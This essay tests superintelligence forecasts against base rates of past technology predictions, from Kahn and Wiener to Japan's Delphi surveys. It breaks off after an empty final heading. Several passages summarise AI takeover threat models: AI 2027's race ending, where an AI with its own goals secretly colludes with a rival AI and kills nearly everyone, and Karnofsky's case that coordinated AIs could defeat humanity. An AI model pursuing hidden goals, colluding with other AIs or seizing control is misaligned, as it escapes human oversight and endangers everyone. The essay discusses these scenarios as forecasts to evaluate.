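# Which predicted technologies arrived, which did not, and what the record says about superintelligence scenarios

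## What the scenarios promise and how to write it down as testable claims

People who forecast very advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually expect it to do science and engineering much faster than people can, and so to deliver speculative technologies within a few years. A speculative technology is one that somebody has described and argued is possible, but that nobody has made work. The usual examples are molecular nanotechnology (machines that assemble products molecule by molecule), cures for most diseases, Dyson swarms (huge numbers of satellites that orbit the sun and collect its light) and spacecraft that travel near the speed of light. Many older technology forecasts named dates that have now passed. Some of those technologies arrived, some stalled and some never came. That record offers a way to test the forecasts about AI, provided that someone first writes them as claims that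 could turn out to be wrong.

Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI forecasting at the evaluation group METR, expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to invent things far faster than people could on their own. She thinks they will probably develop "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" within a year or two of starting (Epoch AI, *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, 2026).

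Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds two arguments in claims like this. The first is that once AI takes over all AI research, it will improve so quickly that it soon surpasses the best human experts. The second is that enough of these AIs would produce the other technologies within a couple of years, because a shortage of excellent workers was the main thing delaying them. Epoch AI considers the first argument quite plausible, or at least sees no bottleneck clearly strong enough to defeat it. The second is the "missing half" of the title. How long a technology takes depends on how hard it is to develop, yet hardly anyone has worked out how hard a Dyson sphere would be. Past forecasts bear mostly on this second argument, since they offer a good deal of guidance on how ideas become working machines but little on how intelligent AI will become.

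### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

By one of several definitions, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which Cotra quotes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. In January 2026 some commentators thought that a model already on sale met OpenAI's definition. Cotra disagreed, and she tries to avoid the term AGI because people keep diluting it. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly all cognitive work. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this too a "fuzzy cloud of a concept", but one still far enough from present systems to be useful.

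An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI ability once AI does the research that improves AI. Cotra and Piper argued in *Continuous doesn't mean slow* that a laboratory whose AI could fully replace its human staff could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold, and that if all those AIs did AI research, they could develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year. This would not require advances in other fields, such as new drugs or rockets. An industrial explosion, in which machines build machines that build more machines, is a separate event and has its own speed.

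People who agree that AGI is close can therefore disagree enormously about what comes next. In another Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra proposed a question to make the disagreement explicit. She asks readers to suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. How many years of progress, at the average pace of the last twenty years, would those fields then make in each calendar year?

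On the classic fast view, AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months. It then needs only months, weeks or days to develop technologies that would have taken people centuries, such as molecular nanotechnology, near-light-speed spacecraft or the emulation of a whole brain in a computer. On what forecasters call the slow view, AI has to automate the physical side of its own production before the feedback loop gets going, but the world still becomes unrecognizable within years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect a modest speed-up or none. The predicted rates therefore range from about one year of progress per calendar year to several hundred, and someone who predicts only "AGI by 2028" has not said which rate they expect.

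### Five stages between an idea and a common product

The word "develop" in Cotra's passage can cover five claims. A technology is *possible in physics* if no known law forbids it. It is *designed* when somebody has worked out the parts and how to build them in enough detail for other engineers to check. It is *demonstrated* when one example works, whatever its price. It is *sold* when customers can buy it or, for a weapon, when an army can field it. It is *widely used* when a large share of the people who could use it do. Each claim needs its own evidence, and decades can pass between stages.

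A correct calculation can come decades before the machine it describes. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for a rocket's motion and calculated that liquid fuels such as hydrogen and oxygen, unlike gunpowder, would produce exhaust fast enough for a rocket to escape Earth's gravity. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. Arthur C. Clarke proposed relaying signals around the world from three satellites above the equator about 19 years before the idea was put into practice. Epoch AI, which gives both examples, chose them because they succeeded, and admits that the record might look much worse if we could see all the failed attempts.

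In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee argued about how long it takes a working machine to become widespread. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about robotics, had visited Starship six years before the conversation. The company's sidewalk robots, which deliver lunch at four miles an hour, worked, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee could not say exactly why, but he guessed that the reasons were reliability, repairs, the robots' need for human help, and thin profits.

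Lee expects 10 to 20 years between a prototype humanoid robot with all the relevant human abilities and the hundred million or billion cheap, repairable machines that would replace human labour. Cotra thinks that today's humanoids lack good brains more than good bodies, a gap AI could close. She asked Lee whether one should simply extend the curve once production of good robots was clearly doubling every year. Starting from 10,000 robots a year, roughly the present scale, yearly doubling gives a total of 100 million after 14 years, which is within Lee's range. Reaching that total much earlier would require faster doubling.

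### Why "eventually" does not give "soon"

Some of the confidence in these scenarios comes from an argument about the long run, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the technological completion conjecture and set out in "The Future of Humanity" (2009). The conjecture is roughly that if scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom presented this as a claim that could be false. It would fail if some physically possible technology were too difficult to develop with any amount of effort, or if a civilization kept inventing things but never developed a technology that was within its reach.

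Even if the conjecture is entirely true, it sets no deadline for demonstrating what is possible in physics, so five years and fifty thousand years fit it equally well. It also concerns capabilities rather than particular machines. If fusion plants one day supply all the energy anyone wants, the conjecture will be satisfied for energy supply even if nobody ever builds a Dyson swarm.

*The Future Will Be Weirder Than That* (Dickens 2026), an essay for animal welfare advocates, makes the step from "eventually" to "soon" explicit enough to check. Dickens thinks another 500 years of human science would, at a minimum, produce molecular nanotechnology and self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from the materials they find. AI that works a hundred times faster would then need about five years to do the same work. To argue that these technologies are possible, he relies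 on Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems* for nanotechnology and on the existence of life for the probes. The argument for the probes is weaker than it looks, because life shows that things can copy themselves but is no evidence that a self-copying machine can also cross between stars, slow down and build a launcher at the far end.

The date comes entirely from dividing 500 years by 100, which works only if all 500 years shrink by the same factor. If a tenth of them were spent on work that faster thinking cannot shorten, such as long experiments or construction, that tenth would still take 50 years and the total would be about 55. Dickens grants in a footnote that some kinds of progress cannot run in parallel, but adds that the AI would also be smarter than people and that 500 years is his upper bound, so his five years could be wrong in either direction. Holden Karnofsky, in his blog Cold Takes,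 also treats the move from "eventually" to "soon" as needing its own mechanism. He proposes the ability to copy human minds, which he thinks could lead to an explosion in productivity.

### Two scenarios, item by item

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is one of the best-known scenarios of this kind, a dated story with two endings. In the race ending, a fictional American company presses on despite signs that its AI has goals of its own. By mid-2028 the AI is far beyond human genius in every field. It strikes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 their joint successor kills nearly everyone. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, but that their median dates were somewhat later, so the story sits toward the early side of what they expected.

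In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably bring "a century in a decade". Ten years would bring as much technological progress as the next hundred would at the last century's pace. To illustrate this, they compress the last century into the decade after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The decade of rapid progress would begin when the world's AI systems can together do about as much research as all human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is likely within two decades, so it could be about 2055 before anyone could show that the claim was wrong.

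The table lists the main technologies in each scenario and the stage that the wording implies. The last column is a judgement based on whether the outcome would still follow without that technology.

| Scenario | Technology | Stage claimed | Date | Does the outcome depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race ending | New robots, a million a month | Widely used | End of 2028 | Yes. Without robots the AI still needs human workers |
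| Race ending | Insect-sized poison drones, new missiles and interceptors | In military service | 2029 | No. Other frightening weapons would lead to the same treaty |
| Race ending | Cures for most diseases | At least sold, probably widely used | 2029 | No. They help to keep the public content |
| Race ending | Silent bioweapons that a chemical spray sets off | In use | Mid-2030 | In part. The AI needs some weapon, though not this one |
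| Race ending | Brain scans of the dead, for study or revival | Scanning demonstrated; revival only a prospect | 2030 | No |
| Race ending | Rings of satellites around the sun | In place on a vast scale | By 2035 | No. They come after the takeover |
| Century in a decade | Medicine that drastically extends healthy life | Widely used, by implication | Within the decade | Not for the claim about speed; entirely for the promise of long life |
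| Century in a decade | Enough material goods for everyone to live as billionaires do now | Widely used | Within the decade | Not for the claim about speed; entirely for the promise of abundance |
| Century in a decade | Dexterous general-purpose robots | Widely used | No year | Not for the claim about speed; probably for abundance |
| Century in a decade | New bioweapons, drone swarms, nanotechnology | Not specified | Within the decade | No. Any one of them would be a grave danger |
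| Century in a decade | Digital beings that may deserve rights | Not specified | Within the decade | No |

The most exotic technology in the race ending, the satellite rings, matters least to the plot because it appears only in the epilogue. A reader who finds the rings absurd has reason to distrust the scenario's pace, but no reason to think that the people in the story survive. The plot depends on robots, and their output of a million a month is about the number of cars that the United States builds now. The scenario also allows for the time it takes to turn a finished design into a product. In mid-2028 new medicines appear every week and pass through the American drug regulator at record speed, which the scenario still describes as "excruciatingly slow". Cures for most diseases are in place during 2029, which leaves at most a year and a half for the tests and approvals.

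In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the company stops to rebuild its AI more safely. In February 2028, testers ask the new model for the most dangerous thing it could do. It produces plans for mirror life, an organism made of mirror-image molecules, which would probably destroy the biosphere. The design alone is alarming, even though nobody has built anything at that point.

MacAskill and Moorhouse protect their claim differently, by making it about an average. They write that even with no progress at all in medicine or high-energy particle physics, the world could still make a century of progress in a decade if mathematics, computer science and the fields that lean on simulation moved fast enough. That is a fair reply to anyone who points to one slow field, but it also means the claim could come fully true without any increase in healthy lifespans. They put drug development among the areas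 where progress would be less explosive, because it depends on slow or expensive experiments. The longer lives in their introduction therefore need a separate argument about medicine.

### Writing a claim that can fail

The first step of the test is to specify the technology, the stage, the date and the odds. Cotra's passage leaves most of these open. "Develop" could mean anything from a design to a product. "Like" means her two technologies are only examples, and "or" means one of them would be enough. "Near-light-speed" has no number attached. The time is counted from when AI agents begin inventing on their own, and observers might never agree on when that was.

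A testable version might be that there is a 70% chance of at least one of two things happening within two years of the day AI first does all the research at a leading AI company without human help. Either a probe of at least a kilogram passes half the speed of light, or a programmable machine builds a working copy of itself by placing molecules where its instructions put them. The thresholds and the percentage are only examples, and Cotra might choose others. The second outcome requires a working copy because IBM researchers had already placed single atoms to order in 1989, when they spelled out the company's name in xenon atoms.

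Epoch AI recommends a similar method. Its example is a self-replicating interstellar probe, which it defines as a machine that can land in a new star system, copy itself from local materials and launch the copies onward at a large fraction of light speed. A machine could do some of these things and not others. The forecaster then describes the AI, for instance as one that can replace any remote worker and needs one high-end chip to run, before estimating the time or resources the probe would take.

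Cotra proposed forecasting a "self-sufficient AI population" instead of AGI. She defines this as AI systems, with chips, power plants and robots, that could keep making more copies of themselves if every human died. She thinks this might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten, by early 2036. Lee, given the same definition, put the chance at under 10% within 20 years and his median at 50 years, with a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. Both expect impressive AI soon, so a discussion of "AGI" might not have revealed that their forecasts were about forty years apart.

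### All of the technologies, or any one of them

Suppose a scenario names five technologies, each with a 50% chance of arriving by the stated date. If the five are independent, the chance that all of them arrive is 1 in 32, or about 3%, and the chance that at least one arrives is about 97%. If a single cause determines that either all five arrive or none do, both chances are 50%.

Real cases presumably lie somewhere in between. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out very capable or disappointing, and each technology has an 80% chance if AI is very capable and a 20% chance if it disappoints. Each technology still has a 50% chance overall.

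| How the five are linked | All five arrive | At least one arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3% | 97% |
| Partly linked, as above | 16% | 84% |
| Stand or fall together | 50% | 50% |

The chance that every technology on a list arrives is at most the chance of the least likely one, however the technologies are linked. Adding a technology with a 2% chance therefore limits that chance to 2% or less. The addition doesn't reduce the chance that at least one arrives, which is always at least the chance of the most likely one.

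People disagree about how tightly the items are linked. Dickens holds that, unless AI progress slows down, superintelligence brings Dyson spheres, molecular nanotechnology, digital minds, self-replicating probes, and stranger things nobody has conceived of. One reader objected under the essay that this assumes AI will soon create every technology anyone has ever proposed. The reader suggested that somebody in 1965 would have been baffled by a future with immensely powerful computers in every pocket and no human spaceflight beyond the moon. Practical and logistical constraints differ from one technology to the next and are hard to foresee.

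The example does show that progress can be lopsided. But Dickens could reply that no single force drove both computers and spaceships between 1965 and now, whereas AGI as he understands it replaces human labour and judgement in every domain at once. In that case, the technologies should tend to arrive together if they were mainly held back by a lack of good thinking, but not if each had its own obstacle.

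All this counts more against promises of general abundance than against warnings of danger. A world where everyone lives like a billionaire in good health needs energy, materials, robots and medicine, all in wide use. Some of these have substitutes (cheap power could come from several sources), but all four needs must still be met. Warnings more often depend on only one of several technologies. A new pathogen, a drone swarm or a nanotechnological weapon would each be enough for a catastrophe, and a weapon need only work once for one owner.

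Some warnings do not depend on anything on the list. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, published on Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that even without superintelligence or exotic inventions, AIs of roughly human ability could come to outnumber people and control more resources, and could then defeat humanity if they coordinated.

A warning can also depend on more than one thing happening. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI needs both a weapon that can kill everyone and a robot economy that can run without people. If it has three candidate weapons, each with an independent 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 88%. If the robot economy also has an independent 50% chance, the chance of having both is 44%, and adding more weapons could not raise that above 50%. Cotra argues that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, or they would not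 survive either, although they could plausibly take over the world while still depending on people for physical work. If Lee is right about robots, extinction on the timetable of *AI 2027* becomes much less likely, but a takeover that keeps human workers alive does not.

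## How often forecast technologies have arrived

Once a scenario names a stage, a date and a probability, readers can compare it with a base rate, the share of similar past forecasts that came true. Several researchers have counted the successes among old technology forecasts, and their success rates range from 14% to 76%. Some of that spread reflects real differences between kinds of technology, but much of it comes from how each researcher defined success, so the percentages mean little without those definitions.

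### Information technology did better than everything else

In 1967 the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright 2002), eight judges from industry and universities independently graded the predictions from 1 to 5. A 1 or 2 meant that the innovation had arrived, a 3 that it might still arrive, and a 4 or 5 that the prediction was wrong. Albright counted a prediction as correct if its average grade was 2 or better, and about 45% met that standard.

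Albright sorted the items into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, and no other field exceeded 50%. The four best-rated items were cheap high-capacity communication, widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts straight to homes, and lasers with many uses. The four worst were human hibernation for months or years, human hibernation for hours or days, nuclear explosives for jobs such as mining and power generation, and a cheap, reasonably effective ground-based defence against ballistic missiles. Albright's explanation is that computers and communication equipment were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967 and continued to do so; human hibernation had no such trend.

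Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected to do about twice as well. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely before 2000, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". That is ambiguous, since agreeing that something is very likely is not the same as giving it a 95% chance. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, found a clue in their next list, where they describe 25 less likely innovations as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If they thought all of the first 100 were more likely than that, they gave each one a chance above 83%. They were overconfident even if "very likely" starts at about 65%.

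In 1976, George Wise found a similar success rate for an earlier period. Fewer than half of the technology forecasts Americans made between 1890 and 1940 had come true.

Army scientists later found the same gap between fields in a much more successful set of forecasts. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 statements from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. The statements came from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by a defence analyst, an Army planning project and a thriller by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements in their own areas from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, anyone in a technologically developed country had built and tested a complete system, offered one for sale, or put one into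 use, even as an experiment.

The average grade was 0.76. The 38 statements about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, and the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Sensing did best, at 0.95. Weapons for targets in plain view, a group that included airborne lasers and electromagnetic guns, did worst, at 0.50. Kott and Perconti think the reasons for the gap are far from obvious. Albright's explanation fits sensors and computers well enough, but testing it would require cost histories for the weapons.

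### Arriving at all and arriving on time

Neither of these studies penalised a forecast if the technology arrived years early. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used a stricter rule. It allows an error in either direction of up to 30% of the horizon, which is the number of years between a forecast and the date it names. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeds if the event happens between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, about 38% of forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, but only 14% of those with horizons of 11 years or more. Fye and colleagues excluded horizons above 20 years as outliers, so the 14% is weak evidence about forecasts for the distant future.

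Carie Mullins, one of the four authors, repeated the exercise for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far it could trust long-range forecasts. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covers forecasts made at least ten years ahead, drawn from 16 documents by organisations such as NASA, the United Nations and the Club of Rome. Under the same 30% rule, 47 of 128 technology forecasts (37%) succeeded, as did 152 of 423 forecasts (36%) across all subjects, including population, energy and the economy.

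One of the 16 documents was a 1964 study by RAND, an American research institute. It was an early Delphi survey, which asks experts the same questions in several rounds and shows them the group's earlier answers. Japan's government later adopted the method for its own technology forecasts. Mullins prints RAND's record as 11 successes out of 61, or 16.4%, but 11 of 61 is 18.0%. 16.4% is the rate for 10 of 61, which is the result for expert surveys as a group. That group excludes one RAND forecast, which came from a scenario exercise, and includes one expert forecast from elsewhere. The 18% figure is almost certainly right, because the successes of the 16 documents add up to 152 only if RAND has 11.

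The other problem is that the successes Mullins lists by subject add up to 147, five short of the total. If all five missing successes were technology forecasts, the technology rate would be 41% instead of 37%.

Some of the failures in Mullins's data were errors of timing. Of the 423 forecast events, 236 (56%) had happened by the time of the study, but 84 of those fell outside their forecast window. Some came too early, which the rule counts as a failure just as it does coming too late. The RAND experts expected soldiers to have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, but Mullins points out that the bazooka had existed since 1942.

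Among the events that happened, both studies found that forecasts were as likely to be too pessimistic about dates as too optimistic. The other 187 events in Mullins's sample have no date to compare, and nearly all of them will be late if they ever happen. When they are included, the forecasts were clearly too optimistic overall. Scientific American reached a similar conclusion in a report card on Isaac Asimov's 1964 forecasts, finding that almost every new technology takes longer than science fiction writers imagine.

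Mullins also found that success did not fall with distance. The rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 37% beyond that. But the window for success widens with the horizon, from three years either side for a ten-year forecast to nine years either side for a thirty-year one. Mullins calculated that a random guess would land in the window 12% of the time at ten years and 32% at thirty. The ten-year forecasts therefore did nearly three times as well as guessing, while the most distant ones did little better than guessing. Even this comparison overstates the success of guessing, because it assumes that every event happens within 59 years.

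Success rates also varied by forecasting method. In Mullins's sample, forecasts that extended measured trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for expert surveys. Fye and colleagues had concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and trend methods at predicting when. Mullins's figures do not support the claim about experts, since only 19 of 58 events from expert surveys ever happened, compared with 52 of 78 from trend forecasts. The experts may have had harder questions. A satellite's data rate has a trend that forecasters can extend, but a universal vaccine has none, and neither do the subjects of most forecasts about speculative technology.

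### Strict and lenient judges

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, has published predictions since the 1980s, and assessments of their accuracy vary unusually widely. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains 147 predictions for 2009. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil graded 115 of them entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, or 86% in total. Other forecasters who grade their own work are about as generous. Andy Hines, a professional futurist, reported in *More on technological forecasting accuracy* that 66% of his forecasts from the 1990s were correct and another 22% essentially correct.

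Outsiders graded Kurzweil's predictions much lower than he did. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, a 2013 project, nine volunteers graded his predictions for 2009. They marked 42% as true or weakly true and 46% as false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers marked 30% as true or weakly true and 57% as false or weakly false. His predictions for 2019 did even worse in a later project, which gave almost three times as many false grades as true ones.

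The lowest figure, 7%, comes from a critic who went through Wikipedia's list of 59 Kurzweil predictions and accepted only the four that had come true as written. The list draws on several books and many dates, so it is a different set of predictions from the one behind the 86%. Still, the critic would clearly have rejected much of what Kurzweil called essentially correct. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* seems right to call scoring him "a difficult and contentious exercise".

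The same critic disagrees with Holden Karnofsky about whether futurists' general record is good enough to justify taking long-range AI forecasts seriously. Karnofsky wanted a sample of people who were not famous for having been right, so he chose three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and asked the consultancy Arb Research to check what they had predicted outside their fiction. Arb gathered 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and graded each prediction as right, wrong, or ambiguous or a near miss. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports the results for horizons of 30 years or more and leaves the ambiguous cases and near misses out of its percentages. The last column below counts them as failures.

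| Writer | All predictions | Technology alone | Technology alone, unclear cases and near misses as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% (23 of 52) | 73% (11 of 15) | 48% (11 of 23) |
| Clarke | 47% (129 of 277) | 51% (85 of 167) | 43% (85 of 196) |
| Heinlein | 32% (19 of 60) | 41% (14 of 34) | 35% (14 of 40) |

Karnofsky rates Asimov's predictions as impressive, Clarke's as solid and Heinlein's as bad. In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read books. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky calls the overall record "fine" and argues that modern AI forecasts should do better because they draw on surveys of researchers, thousands of hours of work and explicit probabilities.

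The critic replies that Karnofsky reads the record too generously. Dropping near misses raises the scores, and some of the predictions that Arb marked as right could hardly have failed. One said that people "may well" use computers to foster creativity, and another was a string of questions about what computers might do to professional sport. The critic also doubts the modern probabilities, because in one of the reports that Karnofsky relies on, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 ranges from 34% to 88% depending on a single guess about how cheap computing will become.

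The complaint about near misses matters little. Correcting for them lowers Clarke's and Heinlein's scores by six to eight points, and although Asimov's score drops more, it is based on only 23 predictions. The vague predictions are a bigger worry, because nobody can correct for them without rereading each one. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb gave them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions.

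But Karnofsky and the critic are also addressing different questions. Karnofsky says that even predictions as poor as Heinlein's would be reason enough to take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, while the critic asks whether anyone should rely on such predictions. A success rate between a third and a half supports Karnofsky's conclusion that people should prepare for the possibility, but it doesn't justify expecting any particular technology to arrive on schedule.

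AI may eventually make it practical to repeat this kind of grading with many judges and rules. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tried using two OpenAI models from 2024 to grade the predictions in a single newspaper article by Asimov. The models found ten of Arb's 14 predictions and gave seven of those ten the same grade as Arb. The grades that differed were generally harsher than Arb's.

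### Where the gap between 14% and 76% comes from

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, 11 or more years ahead | Event within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Mullins | 128 on technology, 10 or more years ahead | Event within 30% of the horizon | 37% |
| Albright | 100 innovations, 33 years ahead | Average grade of "good" or better | About 45% |
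| Karnofsky | Three writers, 30 or more years ahead | Right, with unclear cases left out | 32% to 47% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology, 20 to 30 years ahead | Tested, on sale or in use; part marks allowed | 76% |

The success rate for the same set of forecasts depends on the scoring rule. In Mullins's sample, it rises from 36% to 56% if a predicted event counts regardless of when it happens. In Kott and Perconti's sample, the average score is 0.76, but 81% of forecasts count as successes if they only need to be at least half true, and 89% do if they only need to have named a promising line of research that people were still working on. Under that last rule, a forecast of commercial fusion power would have counted as a success in every decade since the 1950s.

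Kott and Perconti had a good reason to accept a tested system, because armies often put off buying new weapons until they need them. The number in service therefore depends on wars and politics as well as engineering. But their 76% is evidence only about achievements like a tested robot vehicle, which is very different from producing a million robots a month.

Their figure also measures more than how often technologies arrived, because the 81 statements include predictions that laser weapons and electromagnetic guns would *not* be available on ground or air platforms. Such predictions score well when the technology fails to arrive. The same is true of the 72% success rate for mental health forecasts over 30 years, which Kott and Perconti cite in support of their own figure. Half of those 18 forecasts said that something would not happen.

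The judges were not entirely independent either. All ten worked for the Army, and the study's conclusion, that long-range forecasts can guide research spending, suited the laboratory that ran it. But Kott and Perconti made the test harder in one respect by deleting the forecasters' hedges. If a forecaster had written that a weapon was possible if research went well, the judges saw an unqualified statement that it would be available.

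Judges can score a vaguely worded forecast leniently or strictly. Open Philanthropy's review of long-range forecasting contrasts a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 with a 1964 RAND forecast of "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988. Anyone can check the first, but to score the second, a judge must decide how often a weather forecast has to be right to count as reliable. The RAND experts also expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and judges could disagree about whether a chess computer qualifies.

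Many forecasts are never graded. Mullins could determine the outcome of only 435 of the 761 that seemed specific enough to check. If all the rest had failed, the success rate would fall to 20%, and if all had succeeded, it would rise to 63%. Neither extreme is likely, but these forecasts could easily change the rate by more than the differences the study tests for.

The gap between Fye and colleagues' 14% and Mullins's 37% probably comes from the choice of forecasts. The two studies used the same rule and shared an author, so differences in rules or judges cannot explain it. In Mullins's sample, 34 of the 65 forecasts from two NASA documents were right, or 52%, against 18% for RAND. NASA was partly predicting its own programmes, such as the data rates of its relay satellites, and could help make those predictions come true.

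Open Philanthropy's review concludes that it is difficult to learn much from past long-range forecasts. Besides the problems of wording and checking, it points out that forecasters rarely gave probabilities, had little incentive to be right, and left no evidence of how hard their questions were. Difficulty matters because a forecaster can score 100% by predicting only obvious things, such as that the world will still have roads. These are good reasons not to treat 37% as a measured constant, but the differences between fields and between scoring rules are too large for these problems to explain.

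### Choosing a base rate for a scenario

A useful base rate comes from forecasts that match the scenario in field, stage and scoring rule. Somebody who predicts better communication software can reasonably start near 80%. Most of the technologies in AI scenarios are machines, medicines or materials, and for those the choice depends on what the scenario promises:

- **A tested example by a named date, however early it comes.** The Army study's 65% for physical technology is the closest match, though it comes from fairly lenient judges. Albright's results outside computing, at 50% or less, suggest going lower.
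- **Arrival close to a named date.** The range is 14% to about 40%, and the top of it includes computing forecasts, so a physical technology belongs somewhat lower.
- **Wide use by a named date.** None of these studies isolates this stage. Since a technology has to exist before it can spread, the rate should be lower than for a first working example.
- **A design that should work.** The studies did not score designs, so they offer no base rate for this stage.

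The cures for most diseases predicted in *AI 2027*, for example, are physical products that would have to be on sale by 2029. Before considering what AI might change, a reasonable starting estimate is that a single new kind of medicine has a 15% to 35% chance of arriving by then. Curing most diseases would require many such successes, so the chance of that should be lower.

The figure should be lower still for more ambitious technologies. Many of the forecasts in these samples were for the next version of something that existed, such as a precision-guided mortar round. A Dyson swarm, like human hibernation, would not be. Arb graded the predictions for difficulty, and the hard ones seem to have done almost as well as the full set, with 25 of 62 right (40%) against 44% overall. But that 40% may be too high, because Arb's graders knew how things had turned out. The label for the top difficulty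 grade also began with the word "prescient", which could have encouraged them to reserve it for predictions that came true.

AI could change the comparison in the other direction. If research ran ten times faster, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's "century in a decade", the scenario's first ten years should be compared with a hundred years of ordinary work, not with the record of ten-year forecasts. None of these studies follows forecasts for a century. The nearest figure comes from Mullins, who looked back only 18 to 54 years and found that 56% of the events in her sample had happened, whether or not on time. The share would presumably be higher after a hundred years. Someone who accepts the tenfold speed-up can therefore give an ordinary forecast a starting probability above one half, even if its date is only ten years away.

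That argument supports scenarios with shorter deadlines much less. Cotra's "year or two" at ten times the usual pace amounts to 10 or 20 years of ordinary work, and fitting a century into two years would take a fiftyfold speed-up. The conversion also applies only to work that goes faster, as with Dickens's 500 years. A technology that needs ten years of trials and construction at their usual pace after the research is done would not arrive within the decade, however fast the research went.

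## Finding out why a technology did not arrive

A low base rate matters less if AI would remove whatever held the old technologies back. To judge whether it would, we need to know why past predictions failed, but most studies of forecasting accuracy only counted outcomes. Japan has a record of both outcomes and causes. Since 1971, its government has run a national Delphi survey about every five years, asking experts when they expect each of several hundred possible developments, called topics, to arrive over the next thirty years. Decades later, other experts graded the old topics and gave reasons for the failures.

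*Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reviewed the grades for the first five surveys. Yokoo worked at the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), which has run the surveys since the fifth. The number of topics grew from 644 in 1971 to 1,149 in 1992, and about 1,300 to 2,500 experts answered each survey. Topics in the first survey included a worldwide hotel reservation system, more efficient materials for solar cells and an emergency ambulance network covering all of Japan.

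In the winter of 2009–10, twelve panels sorted the topics by consensus into fully realized, partly realized and unrealized. They counted a topic as partly realized if only some of it had come true, or if it had come true on one reading of the wording but not another. They ignored the forecast dates. For each unrealized topic, they gave one or more of five reasons: technical problems, social problems, cost, the arrival of an alternative, and low need.

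### Most of the successes were partial

About 70% of the topics had come true at least in part, but far fewer had come true in full. *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査*, a study by Japan's Institute for Future Engineering, gives the shares fully and partly realized about twenty years after each survey. The last column shows how many topics the experts had expected to come true in the short term.

| Survey | Topics | Graded in | Fully realized | Partly realized | Unrealized | Expected soon |
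|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 24% |
| 1977 | 656 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 32% |
| 1982 | 800 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 27% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 13% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 2% |

Weighted by the number of topics, the share realized was 71% at least in part and only 18% in full. The panels were sometimes generous in grading a topic as partly realized. By the end of 2009, they had given that grade to tourism in Earth orbit, AI that imitates the brain's thought processes, and even balancing the Earth's heat budget.

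The share of topics fully realized fell from 28% to 10%, probably because the questions changed rather than because foresight worsened. From the third survey on, the organisers asked more often about widespread use, which depends on social conditions and is hard to judge, so panels often graded those topics "partly" realized. By 1992 the surveys also had hardly any topics that the experts expected to be realized early, which Yokoo found were more likely to come true.

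### Whether the unrealized share shrinks with time

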